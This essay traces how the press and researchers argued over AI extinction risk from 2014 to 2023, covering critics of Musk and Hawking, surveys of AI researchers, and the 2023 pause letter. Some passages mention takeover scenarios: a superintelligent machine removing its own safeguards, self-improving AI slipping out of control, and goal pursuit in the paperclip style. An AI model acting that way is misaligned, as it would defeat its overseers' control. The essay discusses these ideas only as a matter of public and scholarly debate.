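As part of his evidence, Sofge checked Musk's claim that the leading AI companies recognised the danger and had taken great steps to ensure safety. Musk had invested in one AI company, Vicarious, to keep an eye on the technology. Sofge asked Vicarious how much time and resources it put into guarding against superintelligence, and found that it put in none. This weakened Musk's claim to inside knowledge, but it would hardly reassure someone who thought precautions were needed. According to CSER, both founders of Vicarious had also signed the January letter.

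Andrew Ng, who had worked on AI at Google and was now chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, provided the most quoted line. The website Fusion interviewed him in late February 2015, in an article that survives as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Its full headline called him "a guy actually working on artificial intelligence", and the reporter contrasted him with Musk and Hawking, who were "not intimately familiar with today's technologies". Ng gave two reasons for his lack of concern:

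- He saw no realistic path from the software that he and others were writing to software that would "turn evil". Human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Translation programs, for example, had gone through nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of it.
- He didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he didn't know how to do anything productive about it now.

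The reporter asked whether Ng foresaw sentient AI in 40 years, and noted that he hadn't really answered. Ng repeated the Mars comparison at a conference in March 2016 (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*) and again a year later in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). Each time, he said lost jobs were the real worry.

Journalists did not hold the reassuring side to the same standard of expertise. *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015), published in *Fortune* on 5 March 2015, cited five people who thought the worries overblown. Three of them, Horvitz, Michael Littman and the neuroscience entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins, worked on machine intelligence. The other two were David Autor, an economist, and Deborah Johnson, a professor of applied ethics. Autor's quotation was about why machines would struggle to replace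 workers, Johnson's was about who is responsible when a drone fires, and neither mentioned superintelligence.

The writer Ramez Naam put the objection most plainly that May, in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* on Marginal Revolution. He wrote of Musk, Hawking and Gates that "none of them are AI researchers" and that, as far as he knew, none had worked substantially with AI. He then quoted Oren Etzioni, Littman, Yann LeCun and Ng. Naam admitted that he wasn't an AI researcher either, though he had managed some. His own argument was that companies had little reason to build sentient machines, because nobody would want a self-driving car with opinions about where to go.

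In July 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks renewed the objection. Musk had said on a Saturday that governments should regulate AI before it was too late. The following Monday, at a robotics event at MIT, Brooks suggested that regulators start with the self-driving system in Musk's own Teslas. He said the common thread among people who gave such warnings was that "they don't work in artificial intelligence themselves", and that those who did knew how hard it was to get anything to work as a product. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* reported similar views from Amazon's and Toyota's robotics executives. By then Musk had helped to set up OpenAI, so the objection was less accurate than in 2014, although funding AI research is not the same as doing it.

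In an interview of the time, quoted in the Tesla owners' forum thread *FSD very far away due to regulations?*, Brooks also explained how he thought outsiders go wrong. When we see a person perform a task well, we know roughly what else that person can do, and he thought people such as Musk applied the same reasoning to machines. This gives the objection substance, because it identifies a mistake that experience would help to prevent.

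By 2018 people could raise this objection without having to defend it. In the introduction to *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews with leading figures in AI, the futurist Martin Ford wrote that warnings had come from very prominent public figures, "none of whom are actual AI experts", and named Musk, Hawking and the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger. This was true of the people he named, but the book's second interview was with Stuart Russell, who had been giving the same warning in public since 2013. Ford also interviewed Hinton and Bengio.

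### Bengio puts the celebrities right

Bengio was one of the experts editors turned to for this purpose. He had the most to say of the researchers in Sofge's January article, and Sofge placed his comments on whether superintelligence was inevitable, and on Musk's comparison with nuclear weapons, just before his own conclusion. Bengio appeared again in the March issue, where Popular Science asked whether the "most prominent geeks" were "false prophets of end times" and answered that even Musk and Hawking didn't necessarily understand AI research well, and had drawn on science fiction for their assumptions. Bengio said that what people in his field did worry about was "the fear-mongering that is happening", which might confuse the public and put off students and investors.

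The worry about investors shows a weakness in this kind of expert testimony. Bengio, LeCun and the founders of Vicarious knew far more about machine learning than Gates or Hawking did, which made them seem more credible. But they also had more to lose if the public became afraid of AI, so their motives were arguably more open to question. There is no sign that they were insincere, and most journalists didn't raise the question.

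In January 2016 *MIT Technology Review* ran an interview with Bengio titled *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016). According to the subheading, people who worried about dangerously intelligent machines were "misunderstanding the state of computer science". The magazine mentioned Hawking and Musk in its introduction and said that Bengio "put things in perspective".

He gave technical reasons. He said some people were "grossly overestimating" recent progress, which had come from many years of small steps and from more data and computing power, and he joked that the field's proper name was "artificial stupidity". Asked about AI that improves itself and slips out of control, he said researchers didn't build AI that way. Learning programs did improve, but very slowly, from millions of examples and in very specialised ways. They also relied on people to label those examples, down to marking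 the pedestrians in a street picture.

The interviewer then asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences of AI. "Absolutely", Bengio replied, adding that he worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and unemployment than about computers taking over. He was rejecting a forecast, but the article's framing made it look as if he rejected the whole subject. He later wrote, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, about how hard it was to change his mind about his life's work.

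### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, complained instead that the warners were trying to hold back technology. Each year it gives a mock prize for the worst such attempt, named after Ned Ludd, the legendary leader of English machine-breakers in the early nineteenth century. On 21 December 2015 ITIF announced ten nominees and opened an online poll. At the top of the list were "alarmists" who were "touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", even including "respected luminaries such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking". Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons were nominated separately, as were the state of Wyoming, for "effectively outlawing citizen science", and the paper industry, for opposing electronic labels.

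After a month of voting, the AI alarmists clearly won, with 27 percent of the vote among ten nominees. ITIF announced the percentage but not the number of votes. Anyone could vote, but the voters were presumably followers of a pro-technology think tank, so the result is very weak evidence of public opinion.

The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, argued that alarm about AI distracted people from its benefits and could discourage the public and private investment that would raise productivity and wages. He called Musk and Hawking "pioneers of science and technology" and said that neither was personally a Luddite. He found it ironic that Musk, who had invested so much in AI, including in making it safe, was setting it back with talk of demons. None of this depends on Musk's or Hawking's lack of credentials in AI. Atkinson's case was mostly about the effects of the warnings, which could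 be bad even if the warnings were true.

The foundation's report also asserted that superintelligence was "a long, long way off", and that this should not be open to debate. Russell and Tegmark responded to this in their reply of 24 December, *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015), writing that surveys of AI researchers had produced estimates ranging from never to not very far off. They added that the hardest safety questions might take decades to answer, so it made sense to start early. On funding, they pointed out that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the two years of debate, including the billion dollars pledged to OpenAI. The harm that Atkinson feared was not yet visible, though investment might have grown even faster without the warnings.

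The two sides also disagreed about who was giving the warning. ITIF named an entrepreneur, Elon Musk, and a physicist, Stephen Hawking. Russell and Tegmark's title referred to "leading AI researchers", and they cited the thousands who had signed the two open letters of 2015. The press followed ITIF, as in Bolton (2016), *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. Bolton wrongly told readers that ITIF hadn't nominated either man by name and that the letter on autonomous weapons had warned about superintelligence turning on its creators.

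### Alexander's list

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, had already replied to the outsider objection in May 2015. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* he recalled that when he became interested in AI risk, around 2007, people told him to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. Then Gates, Hawking and Musk said they were concerned, along with many academics and investors. "So we came back", he wrote, but people then raised the standard and objected that no real experts in the field agreed.

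Alexander thought that Sofge, Fusion and Naam had kept quoting the same few sceptics, so he made his own list. To qualify, a person had to work in AI or machine learning, as either a full professor at a good university with many highly cited papers or a respected scientist in industry. They also had to have made several strong statements that superintelligent AI poses an extreme risk, that a "singularity" (runaway change once machines can improve themselves) is near, or both. He found ten contemporary researchers and added two from the past, Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good.

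Some of the ten were clearly worried. Russell had written of "species-ending problems". David McAllester, a professor in Chicago, had called self-improving machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario". Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error), had said that if we make superintelligent slaves, "then we will have superintelligent adversaries". But the list also included people who expected superintelligence without fearing it, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who looked forward to intelligent machines as humanity's heirs. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun were not on the list. The few worried researchers on it were enough to refute the claim that no genuine AI researcher was worried, but the list couldn't show how common the worry was.

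Alexander didn't want a contest between lists. As he read them, the sceptics kept saying that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic, and the people most concerned about the risk agreed with both points. He quoted LeCun, the most vocal sceptic, as saying that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it". The remaining disagreement was about when to start preparing, and whether AI might improve too suddenly to leave time to prepare later.

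In the comments, one reader raised a different objection, that concern among AI researchers proved little because people who believe in powerful AI are more likely to go into the field. Alexander accepted this as an argument, provided that the same people didn't also dismiss everyone outside the field as ignorant, since that would leave no one to trust. Another reader answered that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is logically possible, but then people can only judge the argument for AI risk itself.

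### Credentials and the missing path

The outsider objection combined a point about credentials, that Musk and Gates were not AI researchers, with a technical claim that nobody knew how to get from existing software to dangerous AI. Most of the articles did not separate the two.

Credentials matter when listeners have only the speaker's word to go on. Musk's "increasingly probable" was such a claim, so it was fair to reply that he was known for cars and rockets. But he had also recommended Bostrom's book, and his lack of credentials didn't make any step in Bostrom's reasoning false. The objection also didn't apply to Russell, who was an AI researcher. Naam's article shows how easily it could replace an answer. He quoted LeCun on what would stop a superintelligent machine from removing its own safeguards, but in the quoted passage LeCun only remarks that most people who ask this are not AI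 researchers.

The technical claim addressed only part of the argument. If Ng and Bengio were right about existing methods, then anyone who thought the danger was close was wrong, and Musk's tone suggested that he thought it was close. Bostrom and Gates, however, had spoken of decades. If the danger was decades away, the lack of a known path to it was a reason to delay research only if early work was useless. Ng's Mars comparison mattered because it was the one version of the objection that would have defeated the case for starting early. Ng supported it by saying that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively, but others thought they did, and the Future of Life Institute was paying 37 groups to try.

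Etzioni gave a different technical reply, which Naam also quoted. He said that the frightening picture of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy" by assuming that a smart computer will create its own goals. Alexander objected that anyone who had read Bostrom would know better, because the paperclip machine does its damage by pursuing the goal that people gave it, not one it created.

A claim that nobody knows a path also holds only until somebody finds one. Russell liked to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford confidently ruled out extracting atomic energy, and that Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. This is only one case, and many distant technologies have stayed distant. But the technical claim needed checking again as AI systems improved, and Bengio suggested a way to do so in his 2016 interview. He said a machine would understand language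 when it could read a paragraph and give reasonable answers to any question about it. He added that "we are still far from that", but by 2023 anyone could try the test on a chatbot.

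## The 2016 dispute over what AI researchers believed

The outsider objection depended on the assumption that people inside the field weren't worried. Journalists had supported this by interviewing a handful of researchers, and Scott Alexander had answered on Slate Star Codex with a list of ten others. Neither method could show how common the worry was, which required asking many researchers the same question. Several groups did so, and their results suggest that many AI researchers gave catastrophe a small but real chance while the press was describing them as unworried.

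### Bostrom's survey

One of the surveys was partly Bostrom's own. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe how they wrote to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. They asked people to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The average probabilities for the two worst outcomes were:

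| Group | Replies | "On balance bad" | "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 13% | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 13% | 18% |

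Müller and Bostrom reported a 31 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. But two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences the two had organised or hosted. The largest group was people interested in building general AI. Walsh pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that these people might be predisposed to expect it early. The most cited authors put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 21 percent, including 8 percent for catastrophe.

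People who thought the subject was silly may also have ignored the questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to answer it and called it biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this by pressing 28 people who hadn't replied, but only three then did, too few to show whether this had happened.

Even so, the survey gave journalists better evidence of researchers' views than calling a few of them would have. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) opened its response to the excitement over Musk and Hawking with the views of the most cited scientists. They strongly expected human-level machines this century but thought the timing very hard to predict.

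### Etzioni's one question

Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI suspected that Bostrom had surveyed the wrong people. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it had honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. Eighty replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, it gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked only when "we will achieve" it. The answers were:

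- In the next 10 years: none
- In the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5 percent (6 people)
- In more than 25 years: 67.5 percent (54 people)
- Never: 25 percent (20 people)

Walsh says the respondents included Geoffrey Hinton and Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who criticised Musk the next year. Hinton's answer isn't public.

*MIT Technology Review* published Etzioni's article about the poll on 20 September 2016 under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He got from the answers to that conclusion in four steps:

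1. He asked the fellows when superintelligence would arrive.
2. He added "more than 25 years" to "never", which makes 92.5 percent.
3. He described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon".
4. He inferred that people who gave either answer did not see superintelligence as a threat.

The poll supports the first two steps but not the others. "More than 25 years" covers both someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 and the fellow who commented "Centuries most likely. But not never". *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, published by BioEdge, quoted that comment while repeating the 92 percent figure. Etzioni was willing to look 25 years ahead on other subjects, and told Inverse that driving would be a hobby by then.

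Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anybody about a threat, whereas Bostrom had. Russell had taken part in Etzioni's poll and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known worriers in the field as evidence that experts weren't worried. Bostrom would have fitted the same category, because he thought the dates in his own survey were too early. They wrote that Etzioni could have used the same data to announce that 75 percent of experts considered superintelligence inevitable. They also asked whether people should ignore climate change because its worst effects are more than 25 years away.

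They were right about the poll, but they presented their own evidence as favorably as they could. They wrote that more than half of the most cited researchers who replied to Bostrom saw at least a 15 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 people in that group had replied, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people, and the figure combines bad outcomes with catastrophic ones.

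Neither side was neutral. According to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, Paul Allen had founded Etzioni's institute partly to counter the message that AI could threaten the human race. Dafoe was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

Etzioni's response, which the magazine added on 2 November, was friendly and short. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that both sides agreed on judging claims about risk by data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. On their remaining differences he wrote that "time will tell", but he didn't explain how a question about dates could measure whether researchers feared AI.

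The poll did show that very few leading researchers expected superintelligence soon. Dafoe and Russell didn't dispute this, and Bostrom's argument didn't depend on more of them expecting it soon.

### Three larger surveys

By the time Etzioni's article appeared, another group had already asked hundreds of researchers about the threat. Katja Grace, John Salvatier, Dafoe and two colleagues ran their survey in May and June 2016 and published the results in 2017 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They wrote to everyone who had published at the two main machine learning conferences of 2015. Grace and a partly different team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and again in October 2023, after the year's public warnings. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the three surveys.

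The main question hardly changed. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, the last being "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom they asked | Authors at two conferences | Half the authors at the same two | Authors at five conferences and one journal |
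| People who took part | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Median probability of "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability of "extremely good" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The median was 5 percent in all three surveys. In a separate 2019 survey, Baobao Zhang and colleagues offered authors from the same two conferences the same five outcomes and got a median of 2 percent, so the figure is less steady than the table suggests. Still, none of these results suggests that the field had dismissed the risk in 2016 and accepted it in 2023.

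The mean chance that researchers gave an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023, even though very pessimistic answers can pull a mean upwards. The share who gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance also fell, from 48 to 38 percent. Both should have risen if the warnings of 2023 had converted many researchers. The wider choice of conferences probably doesn't explain the fall, since researchers from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else. Support for safety research grew, but nearly all of that growth came before ChatGPT.

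A median of 5 percent means that at least half of those who answered in 2016 saw a one-in-twenty chance or more of something like extinction, if such machines were ever built. They said so in a confidential survey that few members of the public would read. The main change in 2023 was that some of the most famous people in the field began to say it in public. In her commentary on the results for AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Grace wrote that until then it had been hard to tell whether the researchers who spoke up were a loud minority or "the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg".

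A researcher could give a risk 5 percent, however, without wanting to warn people about it. Among researchers who answered a question about other people's concerns over future AI, 59 percent in 2022 and 55 percent in 2023 said that these came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Reporters in 2015 mostly asked about Musk, and a researcher could sincerely tell them that he was confused while privately putting the chance of disaster at one in twenty.

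### How much a 5 percent answer is worth

About five in six of the researchers whom Grace's team contacted didn't reply, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer questions about it. The team tried to prevent this bias by keeping the invitations vague and, in 2023, by paying people $50. In 2016 they also compared respondents with a random sample of people who hadn't replied. The respondents had fewer citations and were somewhat more junior, averaging 8.6 years in the field compared with 11.1 for those who hadn't replied. In 2023, though, senior and junior researchers gave much the same probability of an extremely bad outcome. Activists didn't dominate the sample, since only about 10 percent of respondents in the later surveys said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI.

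That last figure also counts against the survey, because if 90 percent of respondents hadn't thought about the question at length, most were giving a quick impression of something outside their daily work. By Ballantyne's standard they might be trespassing, even though the subject was AI. Respondents who had thought about it more gave higher probabilities, which could mean that the arguments are persuasive or that worried people spend more time on them.

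Wording is a bigger problem. In 2023 Grace's team asked half the sample for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The questions are logically equivalent, but answers to one implied a 50 percent chance within 17 years, and answers to the other within 34. Small probabilities may be even easier to shift. In a 2022 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, ordinary college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question included examples of other unlikely events. Grace allowed that the 5 percent might be a "misuse of small probabilities". It seems safest to read it as meaning that respondents thought the outcome unlikely but wouldn't rule it out.

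Other ways of asking gave results on both sides of that. Karger's AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.38 percent. In 2022, 36 percent of language-technology researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war, though only about one in twenty of those eligible took part. Grace's team also put more direct questions about extinction or permanent human disempowerment, and got medians of 5 or 10 percent. (The team's funders included Open Philanthropy, which also pays for research on AI risk.)

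Researchers at University College London produced the result that looks most damaging to the 5 percent estimate of extinction risk. They asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only about 3 percent named existential risk, far fewer than named malicious use, misuse or misinformation. Karanam, who coded most of the answers, called this a corrective to media hype. The result is good evidence that extinction isn't most researchers' main worry. But it doesn't contradict the 5 percent estimate, because someone can think extinction has a one-in-twenty chance in the distant future and still worry more about fake videos at the next election. In Grace's 2023 survey, too, the most common concern was false information.

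For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those invited, to find out what the unworried researchers knew. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence, the second half of Bostrom's argument, or knew only the name. The people least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest.

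Field concluded that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, the outsider objection was partly mistaken, since experts on building AI could themselves be unfamiliar with the arguments about its risks. But the correlations were modest, and about 9 percent of the sample were safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and worry more. Sceptics may also skip this literature because they find its premises implausible. Field had people read a short passage, in some cases one by Russell, and their opinions barely changed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only lacked information.

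### The forecasts ten years later

Much of the case against the first wave was about timing, and by late 2026 some of the forecasts can be checked. AI Impacts reports that the median researcher in the 2016 survey gave AI an even chance of routinely proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 50 years, and of matching the best students in the Putnam, an American undergraduate mathematics contest, within 35.

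Both forecasts were far too cautious. Grace and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system reached silver-medal standard in 2024 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard a year later, and AI has since solved open research problems in mathematics. The survey's wording also required the AI to choose its own theorems, so a strict judge might not count the first milestone yet. Researchers' forecasts were hardly better in 2023, when they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics.

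But researchers also expected some advances too early. In 2016 the median forecast was an even chance that AI would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within five and a half years. In 2023 researchers still placed that in the future. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare, 15 had later forecast dates than in 2016. Researchers seem to have been poor at judging which tasks would prove hard, which counts against Brooks's argument that experience of building products protects people from this mistake.

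In the 2016 survey, the median researcher gave AI no chance of fully replacing AI researchers within ten years. Strictly speaking, that was correct. AI now writes much of the code at the leading AI companies, but people still direct the research. The survey's date for even odds of full replacement was 2066, so that forecast is still undecided.

Outsiders may have done better than experts on the broad question. In early 2017 Walsh asked 200 AI experts, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of a news website when machines would have an even chance of doing most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2061 among the AI experts, 2065 among the robotics experts and 2039 among the readers. Walsh concluded that experts needed to dampen the public's expectations. 2039 is still years away, but the events of the past decade have made it look like the better guess.

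The individual critics have a mixed record. Popular Science reported in 2015 that Yann LeCun thought human-level AI was so difficult, if not hopeless, that superintelligence was moot for the foreseeable future. Within about a decade, superintelligence was a practical concern for AI companies and governments. Andrew Ng said human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Today's leading systems have newer designs and training methods than the software of 2015, but they are still deep neural networks. Current chatbots easily pass the reading test that Bengio proposed in 2016.

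The fellows Etzioni surveyed were right that superintelligence wouldn't arrive within ten years, and the 92.5 percent who expected it after 2041 or never may still be right. Etzioni later proposed warning signs that advanced AI was getting close, summarised in a forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*. They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, such as working out what a pronoun refers to in a tricky sentence. Chatbots now resolve such pronouns easily, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities.

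## The March 2023 letter asking for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, this one asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bengio and Russell all signed it. Most newspapers put the celebrities first, though they could also have presented the letter as a warning from leading AI researchers.

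### What the letter asked for

OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, and the press reported it a week later. It called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories didn't agree quickly.

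During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, which outside experts would audit. The letter also called for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm that AI causes. It did not call for a halt to AI development in general. It also did not define "more powerful", though the institute later suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as the measure.

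The letter gave most of its reasons as questions about whether to let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, to develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or to risk losing control of our civilisation. It was far blunter than the institute's January 2015 letter, which referred only to "potential pitfalls", but it still did not use the word "extinction".

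### Who signed, and who didn't

Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits, according to Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign. More than 1,000 people had signed when news of the letter broke. By 31 March the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signatories, and the total later passed 30,000.

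Some signatories worked for companies that the pause would have affected. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, found three DeepMind employees on the list, but nobody from OpenAI. Hinton, who still worked for Google, didn't sign. Musk was the only one of the three first-wave celebrities to sign. Hawking had died in 2018, and Gates said asking one group to pause wouldn't solve the problem.

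The early list of signatories was unreliable. Somebody shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to publish it widely, and pranksters or opponents added the names of people who hadn't signed. The name of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared and then disappeared. TIME said it couldn't verify every signature. The institute tightened its checks and said two days later that the names at the top were genuine. An early version of the letter also claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, which Altman denied.

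### Nine headlines out of twelve

Twelve headlines from news sites that week suggest whom editors saw as the messenger. Nine of them named Musk, always first:

- Reuters' *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023)
- BBC's *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training*
- Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023)
- Daily Maverick's *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023)
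- *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause* (Kelly, 2023), from CNN
- *Musk, scientists call for halt to AI race sparked by ChatGPT* (O'Brien, 2023), from the Associated Press
- Perrigo's headline in TIME, and those of Fortune (2023) and Semafor

Only Fortune's headline named a second person, Wozniak. The other three named nobody: DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023), *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) and Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*.

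None of the twelve headlines named Bengio or Russell. Mila, Bengio's research institute, did name him in its headline, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), and some reporters gave the researchers more prominence in the text. Hendrix named Bengio first among the field's leading figures, and the BBC quoted Russell at length.

Twelve headlines are a small, non-random sample, but the result is lopsided. The same thing happened in January 2015, though reporters had more of an excuse then, because the deep learning pioneers may not have signed until after the first stories appeared. In March 2023, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, was on the list from the start.

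### Musk's motive and Bengio's

In 2015 critics mostly said that Musk lacked expertise. By 2023 they could also question his motives. The BBC noted that he advised the institute, that he had co-founded OpenAI, left its board and since criticised it, and that Tesla's cars used AI. CNN called the institute "a nonprofit backed by Musk". He was also starting a rival to OpenAI, X.AI, which he incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 and the press learned of in April. A pause on anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have held OpenAI back while his own company got going. The letter also objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", which made it easier to criticise Musk for signing it.

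The institute answered a similar worry, that a pause would let other countries catch up, by saying that six months wasn't long enough for that. Musk said in June that he hadn't thought anyone would actually agree to the pause (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). If that was true when he signed, he can't have been counting on the pause to help his company, and his signature looks more like a gesture than a demand.

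The letter asked Bengio's own field to slow down, so signing it was closer to speaking against his own interests. In a blog post in early April, he wrote that he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier, and that he had changed his mind because AI was advancing faster than he had expected. He was thinking of systems that could pass for a person in conversation.

It is hard to tell whether the messenger or the technology made the second wave of warnings more persuasive. Chatbots impressed the public directly, but they also impressed Bengio, who had told reporters in 2015 and 2016 that the fears were overblown. He might not have warned the public about AI if chatbots hadn't impressed him.

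### What a signature meant

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses, plus nearly every early signatory linked to MIT, 143 people in all. Thirty-seven contributed, and the students spoke personally with 21.

A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario they found in parts of the letter. Almost all, like Musk, had little hope of a six-month pause. One person hadn't read the whole letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

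They signed anyway because they thought companies were developing AI too fast, and they wanted developers, regulators or the public to notice. Most mentioned lost jobs, and several feared disinformation or the concentration of power in a few companies. Baeza-Yates saw that "given the main signatories" the letter could have a public impact. So at least one expert was relying on other people's names to attract attention to the letter, which needed experts like him for credibility.

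Alan Winfield's case shows how little one can infer about a signer's views from a signature. In 2017, Michael Shermer quoted Winfield, an engineer, as calling a takeover by superintelligence improbable. Winfield signed the 2023 letter to draw attention to AI's "extraordinary risks", but the risks he described to Struckman and Kupiec were careless engineering, the treatment of low-paid content moderators, and energy use. He could have signed without changing his mind about superintelligence.

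A few did share the institute's larger fear. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity. Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton's textbook co-author, worried about systems that optimise the goal people specify when they should have specified a different one. Bostrom's paperclip machine illustrates the same problem, though Barto didn't say it could lead to extinction in the remarks the students published.

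The study was a course paper with a small sample that over-represented MIT, and about three quarters of the people contacted didn't contribute. It gives no exact figure for the "large majority", so we can't use it to estimate what share of all signatories feared extinction. But even a handful of such cases shows that signing the letter didn't necessarily mean fearing extinction. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with every part of such a document, but that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

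The 1,500 professors' signatures are therefore better evidence that they thought AI development was moving too fast, since everyone the students heard from agreed with that. The signatures don't show that all 1,500 thought AI might kill everyone. The institute accepted that not all its signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent".

### The objection from present harms

The best-known criticism from researchers who study AI's social effects was that the letter drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. The BBC reported that the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan accused it of focusing on "speculative, futuristic risk". Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, and others objected that it played up a science fiction scenario at the expense of existing problems. Gebru rejected the letter's warning, but the institute had supported it in the first footnote by citing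 a paper she co-wrote on the dangers of large language models.

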